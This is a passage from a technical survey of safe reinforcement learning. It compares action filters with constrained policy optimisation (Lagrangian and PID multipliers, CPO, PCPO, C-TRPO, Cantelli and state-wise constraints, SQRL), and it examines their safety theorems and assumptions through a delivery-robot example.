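because a small change in the proposed speed does not change the executed speed. Multiplying by this matrix keeps the slope for steering and sets the slope for speed to zero. If limits on steering and speed both apply, the matrix contains only zeros and training receives no gradient from that state.

The problem is usually worse when the filter is part of the policy, because the geometry of the projection makes the gradient zero however accurate the critic is. When the filter is outside the policy, the gradient is zero only if the critic is flat. A neural-network critic is never exactly flat, and its errors around the speed limit may leave a slope that leads the policy back to safe actions.

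A recovery policy can cause even more aliasing. If the recovery policy is deterministic, all refused actions in a state lead to the same executed action, and a perfect reward critic assigns them the same value. The task policy then has to find an accepted action through random exploration.

### Remedies and their results

The usual remedy with the filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action:

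$$r_{\text{new}} = r - w\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2.$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.5, the penalty for a proposal corrected to 1 is 0.125 if the proposal was 1.5 and 2 if it was 3. The two proposals no longer have the same value, so training can move the policy towards the safe set. The reward critic also includes penalties at later steps, so the policy can learn to avoid situations where the filter would intervene. But the penalty changes the objective, and the policy may give up reward to stay away from the boundary.

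A reward penalty cannot restore the missing gradient when the filter is in the policy, because the critic's gradient is still multiplied by the same matrix. Earlier work instead adds the squared distance $\|a-\tilde a\|^2$ directly to the policy's loss. This term moves the proposal towards the boundary of the safe set and stops there, because the distance is then zero. In the speed example, it brings the proposal down to 1 but not to 0.6. Ju and colleagues use a similar term, which also keeps corrections small enough for their linear approximation to stay accurate.

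Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the total future penalty for a proposed action. Training subtracts the critic's slope from the policy's gradient without passing that slope through the projection. Like the reward penalty, the penalty critic accounts for future interventions and can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

They tested these remedies in simulation on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns with TD3, and values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result among four weights between 0.1 and 2.

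| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task. The remedies had an advantage in this comparison because the weight for each could be chosen from four options. Returns also varied widely between runs.

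The better remedy depended on where the best safe action was. In the two balancing tasks, the same action usually kept the system safe and earned high reward. That action was far inside the safe set, and the penalty critic could reach it. In navigation, an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so the shortest safe path ran along the boundary. The distance loss was sufficient there and performed best.

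These gains required more training time. Training took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long with the filter in the policy as with it in the environment, because the software had to differentiate through an optimisation problem at each update. The difference was smallest in navigation, where checking an action's safety was simplest. A closed-form correction like that of Ju and colleagues avoids this optimisation, but Markgraf and colleagues did not test one.

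The reward penalty is the simplest remedy to add, but too large a weight can lower the return. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 eliminated corrections but lowered the average return from −11.5 to −45.5. The results also differed for A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy for which the two placements are equivalent. On the pendulum, its return was −177 without a remedy, −25 with the best reward penalty and −7 with the best distance loss. In navigation, every remedy made A2C perform worse, and a penalty weight of 2 reduced its return from −19 to −56.

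Markgraf and colleagues computed the safe sets for all of these filters from known models of the systems. A learned safety critic may accept a non-convex set of actions, such as steering left or right around a post but not straight ahead. The nearest accepted action then jumps from one side to the other as the proposed action changes slightly, and the proofs no longer apply.

In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues leave every safety term out of the task policy's objective so that safety and reward do not compete there. They rely on a proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter does not lower the best achievable reward, but gradient-based training may not find the policy that achieves it. On the quadrotor, TD3 trained with an unpenalised filter in the environment learned a policy that needed about 194 corrections per episode. With a penalty weight of 2, the learned policy needed 46 and earned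 a higher return.

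## Constraining the policy during training

Constraining the policy trains it to avoid risk by itself, whereas a policy trained through a filter may keep proposing dangerous actions that the filter corrects. In constrained optimisation, the critic estimates the expected future cost $Q_C(s,a)$. If the cost is the failure indicator and the episode ends at failure, this expected cost equals the failure probability defined earlier.

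### What the cost critic has to get right

The policy update compares each action with the policy's average action in the same state. The cost advantage is

$$A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a')],$$

and the reward advantage $A_R$ has the same form. Training makes actions with a high reward advantage more likely and actions with a high cost advantage less likely.

Some critic errors that would ruin a filter are harmless when the critic is used to constrain the policy during training. Suppose the critic overestimates the risk of every action on the river bank by 0.03. The advantages stay the same, so the policy update does too, but a filter with a threshold of 0.02 would now block even the detour. Or suppose the robot crosses two bridges equally often, each with a true risk of 0.04, and the critic scores them 0.01 and 0.07. The average is correct, so the estimate of the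 policy's expected cost is too, but a filter with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the first bridge and block the second.

Errors in the critic that cancel under the current policy may not cancel after the next update. Training shifts the policy towards the bridge whose risk the critic underestimates, so the robot crosses that bridge more often. Most constrained algorithms have a safeguard against this. They decide whether the policy is over budget by adding up the cost of real episodes, which reveals when the robot fails more often than the critic predicted. The critic needs to be accurate only in states that the current policy visits. These change with every update, so most of the algorithms below are on-policy and collect new data each round.

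### A price on cost

Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a price. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost and $d$ for the budget. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the return that the agent gives up for each unit of cost. An algorithm improves the policy at the current price, measures the cost $\hat J_C$ and adjusts the price:

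$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the safety limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

A designer could also set the penalty coefficient by hand, but small differences in it can drastically change the results. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred a very high constraint cost with a coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

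Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train a single critic on $r - \lambda c$, the reward at each step minus the cost weighted by the multiplier. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the slower parts stay nearly constant while the faster ones adjust. The critic uses discounted cost, but the multiplier is updated using the original constraint, which need not be a discounted sum. With a failure limit, the multiplier can therefore depend on the full count of failed episodes, even though late failures carry less weight in the critic. Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy that meets the constraint if every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. This assumption would hold, for example, for a robot that can always learn to stay in its depot.

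PPO-Lagrangian builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular on-policy algorithm that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. It replaces PPO's reward advantage with $A_R - \lambda A_C$, which takes relatively little new code (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) train separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier $\lambda$ can change quickly. If $\lambda$ jumps from 50 to 150, the penalised value of crossing the icy bridge falls from $10 - 50 \times 0.04 = 8$ to $10 - 150 \times 0.04 = 4$. A single critic would have to relearn this value from experience, but with separate estimates of 10 and 0.04 it can be recalculated immediately. Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$,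 since a large $\lambda$ would otherwise produce very large policy updates.

### The bridge at a price of 100

Crossing the icy bridge returns 10 at a risk of 0.04, and the detour returns 6 at no risk, so their penalised returns are equal when $0.04\lambda = 4$, or $\lambda = 100$. With a smaller multiplier the best policy always crosses, and with a larger one it always takes the detour. At exactly 100, every mixture of the two routes has the same penalised return, so maximising that return doesn't favour the constrained optimum, which crosses on half of the trips, over any other mixture.

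Suppose each round of training finds an optimal policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$, and $\eta = 1{,}000$. At $\lambda = 70$, the robot crosses, its expected cost is 0.02 over budget, and $\lambda$ rises by 20 to 90. It crosses again, and $\lambda$ rises to 110. It then takes the detour, which is 0.02 under budget, and $\lambda$ falls back to 90. The two routes then alternate forever. Over many rounds, the average cost is 0.02, which meets the budget, and the average return is 8. But only one policy can be deployed when training stops, and half of the time it is the one that crosses on every trip and exceeds the budget.

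A neural-network policy changes gradually, so the alternation becomes a smooth oscillation. Let $p$ be the probability of crossing, and start at $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 80$. The penalty is too small to deter crossing, so $p$ rises, which puts the robot over budget and makes $\lambda$ rise too. When $\lambda$ reaches 100, $p$ stops rising, but the robot is still over budget, so $\lambda$ keeps increasing. It peaks near 120, when $p$ is back at 0.5, and the high penalty makes $p$ continue to fall. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, so it always lags behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag, about a quarter of a cycle, in the training curves of simulated robots.

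*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general weakness. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, but no fixed pair of multipliers singles out that policy, because the multipliers under which it is optimal make all policies equally good.

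To fix this, they train one policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, and they keep updating the multiplier after training. They prove that the long-run average then meets the constraint with probability 1, with a return close to the best possible. For a fleet of delivery robots with a budget of 0.02, each failure would raise the multiplier by $0.98\eta$ and each trip without one would lower it by $0.02\eta$, so it would take 49 trips without failure to offset one failure. This method suits an operator who cares about the yearly total of failures, but the fleet takes its risks in bursts and has to keep counting failures for as long as it runs.

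Another option is to save the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each trip. Storing every policy is impractical for large networks, and averaging their parameters generally does not produce a policy with their average behaviour.

### What a zero duality gap promises

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, supply the theorem that papers often cite in support of Lagrangian methods. For each price, the dual function gives the best penalised return. In the bridge example it is

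$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi\big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)\big] = \max\{10 - 0.04\lambda,\ 6\} + 0.02\lambda.$$

It equals 10 at $\lambda = 0$, falls to 8 at $\lambda = 100$ and rises again after that. No value of $D$ can be lower than the best return within the budget, and the duality gap is the distance between that return and the lowest value of $D$. Here both are 8, so the gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues prove that this holds in general if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the budget with room to spare. (A budget of zero breaks the second condition, because no policy can cost less than nothing.)

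The result is not obvious, since the expected return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof relies on the fact that any two policies can be mixed to give a third, whose discounted visits to states and actions are a weighted average of theirs. Its return and cost are the same weighted average. If the delivery robot had to always take the same route, the best return within the budget would be 6 and the lowest value of $D$ would still be 8, leaving a gap of 2.

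The theorem therefore guarantees that searching over penalty weights, an easy convex problem, finds the best achievable return. However, the policy trained at the best weight may not achieve that return or meet the budget. At a weight of 100, for example, always crossing solves the penalised problem as well as crossing half of the time.

The theorem also covers all possible policies, but a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting gap by the network's approximation error times a factor that grows with the multiplier and with $1/(1-\gamma)$. They acknowledge that common networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. If the bridge lies to the left and the detour to the right, a policy with a bell-shaped distribution over steering angles cannot take each route half of the time without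 often driving straight at the river. The argument also assumes that reinforcement learning comes close to the best policy for each value of the multiplier. The argument can fail if the budget must hold for a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case with a positive gap that disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment.

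### Damping the multiplier

The plain multiplier update is what control engineers call integral control, because it reacts only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues replace it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the type found in many thermostats and motors:

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\}.$$

Here $\Delta = \hat J_C - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of excesses, which never drops below zero, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three weights, and setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the plain update.

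In the bridge example, the proportional term damps the oscillations in $p$, the probability that the robot crosses. It raises the penalty weight as soon as the robot crosses too often, then removes this increase as $p$ falls back towards 0.5. The weight then overshoots less, so each swing is smaller than the last. With exact cost estimates and small steps, $p$ settles at 0.5 and the final policy meets the budget. The derivative term acts earlier, while the robot is still under budget. If the cost climbs from 0.005 to 0.015 against a budget of 0.02, the derivative term already raises the penalty weight.

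Stooke and colleagues found that a large $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the return fell. Adding a proportional term kept the multiplier steady over a wide range of $K_I$. Later experiments suggest that this tolerance does not extend to every case. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), changing only $K_D$ moved the average cost in a simulated pushing task from about 35 to 121. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, with several constraints at once, the cost followed its limits stably only in a narrow range of settings.

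The break-even multiplier also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the operator makes the reward for each parcel ten times larger, its value at the bridge rises from 100 to 1,000, and a controller tuned for the old scale takes ten times as long to reach it. Stooke and colleagues compensate by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so a given multiplier has roughly the same influence whatever the units.

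Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead recalculate the Lagrange multiplier from each batch of trajectories. For a fixed policy, minimising the ordinary Lagrangian sets the multiplier to zero when the policy is under budget and to its maximum when it is over. Their multiplier rises continuously with the sum of the policy's mean cost and a second average cost that gives more weight to trajectories with high penalised returns. It becomes positive once that sum, calculated with a multiplier of zero, exceeds the budget. If high-return trajectories have about the same cost as the rest, this happens when the mean cost is about half the budget. The early reaction can prevent overshoot, but it can also leave part of the budget unused. For the method to end at the exact constrained optimum, one of its settings must have a value that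 depends on the optimal multiplier, which the designer does not know beforehand.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian methods above set the price from costs that they have already measured, and do not check in advance what the next policy will cost. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, tries to choose each update so that the next policy stays within budget. This requires predicting the cost of a policy that has not yet run. An exact formula exists:

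$$J_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ describes how often the new policy $\pi'$ visits each state, with later visits discounted. The agent has no data from $\pi'$, so CPO substitutes the states that the old policy visited. The substitution is accurate only if the two policies behave alike, so CPO limits the average KL divergence between them. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the policies within the limit form the trust region. With $\pi_k$ for the current policy, the update is

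$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The policy update uses the cost critic to estimate $A_C$, which it averages over the states in the latest batch. Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the budget.

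For a network with thousands of parameters, this is still too hard to solve directly. CPO therefore treats the return and the cost as linear in the change of parameters $x$, and the KL divergence as quadratic:

$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad e + b^\top x \le 0, \quad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, $e = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the present excess, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. When the cost constraint and the KL limit both bind, the solution is

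$$x = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

Like $\lambda$, $\nu$ sets the weight on cost, while $\kappa$ scales the step to fit the trust region. CPO computes both from scratch at every update rather than keeping a running sum that could lag behind.

In the bridge example, a robot trained with CPO that starts at $p = 0.1$ is well below its cost limit. The Lagrange multiplier is therefore zero, and CPO raises $p$ in steps until it reaches 0.5. It stops there because any further increase would violate the cost constraint, and the multiplier at that point is $4/0.04 = 100$. Unlike the plain Lagrangian update, CPO can stop at the mixed policy.

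That outcome assumes exact estimates. If a batch contains 1,000 trips and the true failure rate is 0.02, the number of failures averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the measured rate is often a fifth too high or too low. The linear and quadratic approximations add their own errors. CPO therefore finishes with a line search. It tries the full step, recalculates the cost prediction and the KL divergence without the approximations, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. The check reuses the old batch, so it cannot detect problems in states that only the new policy will visit.

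If a bad update has taken the policy far over budget, no policy in the trust region may be able to meet the constraint. CPO then ignores reward and takes the largest step that reduces cost:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

It repeats such recovery steps until the constrained problem has a solution again.

Achiam and colleagues create a safety margin by adding a term to the true cost. The term is a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This model is a fixed-horizon safety critic, used here as part of the training cost. The added term gives the agent a signal as it approaches an unsafe state, before it enters one, and in their experiments it almost cancelled out the violations that the approximations caused.

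### Projection and a reshaped trust region

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang et al., 2020) splits each policy update into two steps. The first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring cost. The second moves the result to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint. This resembles projecting an action onto the safe set, but PCPO projects the policy, and only during training.

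A policy with two parameters shows how this differs from CPO. Let the trust region allow steps of length 1, with $g = (3, 4)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, so that only the second parameter affects cost. The best step for reward alone is $(0.6, 0.8)$.

| Cost before the update | CPO step | Predicted change in return | PCPO step | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 under budget | (0.995, 0.1) | +3.4 | (0.6, 0.1) | +2.2 |
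| 0.3 over budget | (0.954, −0.3) | +1.7 | (0.6, −0.3) | +0.6 |
| 1.5 over budget | (0, −1) | −4.0 | (0.6, −1.5) | −4.2 |

In the first two cases, CPO uses the whole trust region and turns the step sideways, which earns more reward for the same cost. In the third case, CPO cannot reach the budget and ends 0.5 over it. PCPO returns to the budget in one update by the linear prediction, but its step has a length of 1.6 and leaves the trust region, and the prediction is less reliable outside that region. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues' bound on the new violation grows with the old one. PCPO needs no separate recovery rule or line search, and Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and more reward than with earlier methods, averaged over four tasks.

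CPO and PCPO both draw an ordinary trust region and then cut off the part that is over budget. In 2024, Nikola Milosevic and colleagues proposed C-TRPO, which changes how the algorithm measures the distance between policies. To the KL divergence it adds a term that grows without limit as the new policy's cost approaches the budget, so that every policy at a finite distance is safe. One suitable term is

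$$\frac{u'}{u} - 1 - \ln\frac{u'}{u},$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the unused budgets before and after the update. For a robot that crosses on a quarter of its trips, the unused budget is 0.01. Halving it adds 0.19 to the distance, and using up all but 0.0001 adds 3.6. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches the limit, whereas CPO can go right up to it in one step. The algorithm still has to estimate the new policy's cost from old data, so it can end up over budget by mistake. It then reduces only cost, and it can continue until the cost is below a stricter limit, which prevents it from hovering at the boundary.

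### Constraining more than the mean

All of these methods limit only the average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds a level $\ell$. They first posted the method in January 2026 and now call it Canary. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often any random quantity can lie far above its mean. To keep the probability of exceeding $\ell$ at or below $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

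$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\ \le\ \ell,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $C$. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit. If the delivery robot's time on the pavement varies with a standard deviation of 10 seconds and the limit is 150, its average must not exceed 80 seconds.

If the distribution were a bell curve, about two standard deviations would be enough. Tangri and Calliess argue against assuming this, because in two of their tasks the assumption would have understated the probability of exceeding the limit by factors of tens of thousands or more. In three simulated tasks with a target violation rate of 2 per cent, their method settled at rates between 0.2 and 1.6 per cent, but it usually earned much less reward than less cautious methods.

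The update follows CPO, which needs quantities that can be summed over time steps. The mean cost can be computed this way but the variance can't, so Tangri and Calliess give the policy the running total $y$ as an extra input and assign each step the value $c^2 + 2yc$ (without discounting). If the total so far is 3 and the next cost is 2, this value is $4 + 12 = 16$, which is the increase in the squared total from 9 to 25. The expected sum of these values, minus the squared mean, is the variance. If no policy in the trust region meets both the mean and the variance constraint, the algorithm first brings the mean below $\ell$, then works on the Cantelli constraint, and only then returns to maximising reward.

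This improves on counting violations because every episode with some cost provides information, whereas at a rate of 2 per cent only one episode in 50 contains a violation. It does not help with the icy bridge, where the total cost is either 0 or 1. For a limit of 1, the Cantelli condition then reduces to a failure probability of at most 0.02, which is the same as the original budget and just as hard to estimate.

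State-wise methods limit the cost of each step instead of the total. ASCPO, which Weiye Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, tracks the highest cost so far and records how much each step raises it. Costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 give increases of 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the episode's maximum cost, 0.7. A trust-region method can then constrain that sum. ASCPO limits the sum's mean plus a multiple of its variance, so that the highest cost stays below the limit with high probability.

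Another approach is to train a network to output a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these multipliers oscillate even more than a single multiplier does, partly because the network's large multipliers for hazardous states spread to nearby safe states.

### A multiplier and a filter together

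SQRL and the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the same safety critic to constrain the policy and to filter its actions. When SQRL learns the real task, it adds a priced constraint to the policy's objective. Leaving out a bonus for varied behaviour, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[Q(s,a) - \lambda\big(Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) - \varepsilon\big)\Big],$$

averaged over recorded states, where $Q$ is the reward critic. The multiplier rises when the average estimated risk exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the filter refuses single actions above the same $\varepsilon$. Because $\lambda$ responds to the critic's scores and not to counted failures, a critic that misses a hazard misleads the training and the filter alike.

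Bharadhwaj and colleagues combine a Lagrange multiplier with a trust region. Their policy update maximises the reward advantage minus the risk advantage times the multiplier, while limiting the KL divergence from the previous policy. They derive the filter's threshold from the same safety constraint, which becomes stricter because their critic deliberately overestimates risk.

If the budget and the threshold are both 0.02 at the bridge, the constraint still allows half of the policy's proposals to be crossings, and the filter blocks every crossing. The multiplier therefore reduces refused proposals but may not eliminate them. Different values may serve the operator better. With a budget of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.05, the robot can cross the icy bridge on half of its trips and earn 8 on average, and the filter still refuses a crossing with a damaged wheel, which has a risk of 0.3.

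The designer also has to decide whether the multiplier should respond to the actions the policy proposes or only to what happens after filtering. If it responds only to failures that occur while the filter is on, a good filter will prevent nearly all of them and keep the measured failure rate under the limit. The multiplier then falls to zero, and the policy can propose the bridge on every trip without penalty. The constraint of Bharadhwaj and colleagues partly has this problem because it includes the previous round's failure rate, which comes from filtered episodes. SQRL avoids it by applying the multiplier to the estimated risk of the policy's proposed actions, whether or not the robot carries them out.

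## What each method guarantees, and under which assumptions

Researchers have proved safety theorems for both action filtering and constrained policy optimisation, but the theorems bound different quantities. Some bound the expected cost of a policy, while others bound the probability of a failure or the share of dangerous actions that a filter accepts. The guarantees also start to hold at different points in training. Achiam and colleagues point out that with a Lagrangian method, only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to meet the cost budget, and any earlier policy may exceed it.

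### The cost after one update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has a theorem that covers the policies along the way. If an update solves CPO's constrained problem exactly, the new policy's expected discounted cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\delta$ the limit on the KL divergence. To find $\epsilon_C$, take the new policy's average cost advantage in each state, measured with the old policy's advantages. The largest absolute value over all states is $\epsilon_C$. The fraction is the most by which the new policy can exceed the budget.

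The policy can exceed the budget because CPO predicts its cost from states that the old policy visited. The new policy acts slightly differently at each step, and the differences build up along a trajectory. Achiam and colleagues prove that the two policies' discounted state visits differ in total by at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between their action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). The KL limit keeps that average distance at or below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Each unit of difference in visits changes the predicted cost by at most $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying these three factors gives the fraction above.

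The fraction is about 140 when $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the settings that Oh and colleagues used for CPO, and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the theorem does not rule out any possible violation. The bound is even further above the maximum for a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, which raises the fraction to about 560, while their budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10. Reducing the fraction to 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$ with the same $\epsilon_C$ would require lowering $\delta$ to about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next.

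The theorem is still useful for designing the algorithm. The worst-case excess cost shrinks to zero as the step does, so CPO's cost prediction is reliable close to the current policy, which is why CPO uses a trust region. If a robot keeps exceeding its budget, dividing $\delta$ by four halves the worst-case excess. The possible excess does not add up over hundreds of updates, because each update starts from the current policy's own cost.

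Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps every policy within the budget, provided that the first policy is within it. This update adds a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ to the predicted cost, so a larger step needs more unused budget. With the numbers above, the penalty's coefficient is about 1,400. They judged the resulting steps too small to be practical and replaced the penalty with the trust region. CPO therefore only approximates the safe update. Its theorem bounds the error of that approximation but does not cover errors in the critic or in the measured cost.

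### What a cautious critic adds

Bharadhwaj and colleagues start from the same inequality and use their critic's deliberate overestimation to offset the excess. Let $B$ stand for the fraction in CPO's bound, and let $\Delta$ be the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. With probability at least $1-\omega$, the failure probability $V_C$ of the new policy satisfies

$$V_C \le \chi + \zeta + B - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

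Here $\chi$ is the failure probability the designer allows, and $\zeta$ is the error in the old policy's measured failure rate. This error shrinks as the robot collects more data.

The overestimate has to be large enough to cancel $B$. With $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, this takes a $\Delta$ of 1.4. Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, because it depends on the new policy, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues insert its largest possible value, 2. The condition then becomes

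$$\Delta > \frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} + (1-\gamma)\zeta,$$

which is about 28 for the same $\delta$ and $\gamma$. But they cap the critic's scores at 1, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot shift an advantage by more than 2. At these settings, no usable critic meets the condition.

Training the critic to be even more pessimistic would not solve the problem because, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues note, the filter would then find no acceptable action and the robot would stop acting. Choosing the least risky sampled action instead prevents this, but they acknowledge that it breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They also interpret $V_C$ in the theorem as the undiscounted probability of failure, but the inequality they take from CPO applies to discounted cost, in which late failures count for less.

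Another theorem bounds the total number of failures during training. If the designer tightens $\chi$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the updates, the number of failures in the first $T$ transitions grows no faster than $\sqrt{|S||A|T}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Quadrupling the number of transitions doubles this bound, so the failure rate falls towards zero. For example, with an allowance of exactly $1/\sqrt{t}$ and one episode per update, the allowances add up to about 200 failures over 10,000 episodes and 400 over 40,000. The proof again requires $\Delta$ to be large enough to cancel $B$, and the bound is infinite for a robot with continuous states.

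### SQRL's theorem and its premises

SQRL first trains its critic where failures are tolerable and then learns the real task with the filter on. Its theorem limits the discounted failure probability of every policy in this second phase to the threshold $\varepsilon$. The central idea takes one line. Let $\bar\pi$ be the filtered policy, and suppose that the critic gives the exact risk of each action when $\bar\pi$ chooses all later ones. Then the risk in any state that is not yet a failure is

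$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

because the filter has removed every action with a higher score, and an average of numbers below $\varepsilon$ is also below $\varepsilon$. The limit does not grow with the length of the trip, since each score already includes the later steps.

The theorem assumes an exact critic. If the critic instead underestimates the risk of accepted actions by at most 0.05, the limit rises only to $\varepsilon + 0.05$. Keeping the critic accurate for the current policy is difficult, because the policy changes with every update and the published algorithm for the second phase has no step that retrains the critic. The critic can then underestimate the risk, as in the earlier example with five bridges, where the robot failed on 7 per cent of trips although every crossing passed a threshold of 0.02.

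The environment may change between the phases as well. In one test, Srinivasan and colleagues increased the foot friction of a simulated four-legged robot by 25 per cent for the second phase, so a critic that was exact in the first phase would no longer be exact. Their implementation also departs from the theory in the first phase. When they trained the critic, they drew the later actions from the unfiltered policy because the early critic rejected too many safe actions. The critic therefore scores a policy that is usually riskier than the filtered one, which makes the filter stricter than intended.

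The theorem also assumes that the training data covers every state and action the robot will meet in the real task. But a new task is likely to lead to new states. In another test, the four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of unfamiliar inputs to future work.

They also require every state that is not a failure to offer an action that can lead to another such state. Most machines with momentum violate this assumption. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the example of a chain of states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ in which only $s_n$ is a failure, but every action leads one step further along the chain. Entering $s_1$ therefore makes failure inevitable, and $s_{n-1}$ violates the assumption because every action there leads to $s_n$. The same is true of a robot sliding down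 the wet ramp. With a simulator, a designer can look for such states by working backwards from recorded failures to the last action that affected whether the failure happened. Even where the assumption holds, it is too weak for the argument above, which needs an action that scores below $\varepsilon$. An action with a 1 per cent chance of avoiding failure satisfies the assumption but scores far too high.

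The published proof also assumes that every action either leads directly to failure with probability above $\varepsilon$ or never does. The icy bridge violates this assumption when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because crossing it fails with probability 0.04. The averaging argument does not need this assumption.

Even if every premise holds, the theorem limits only a discounted probability, and the discount is severe. The default settings are a threshold of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7. Suppose a robot has a 4.7 per cent chance of failing at each step. Its score is then always

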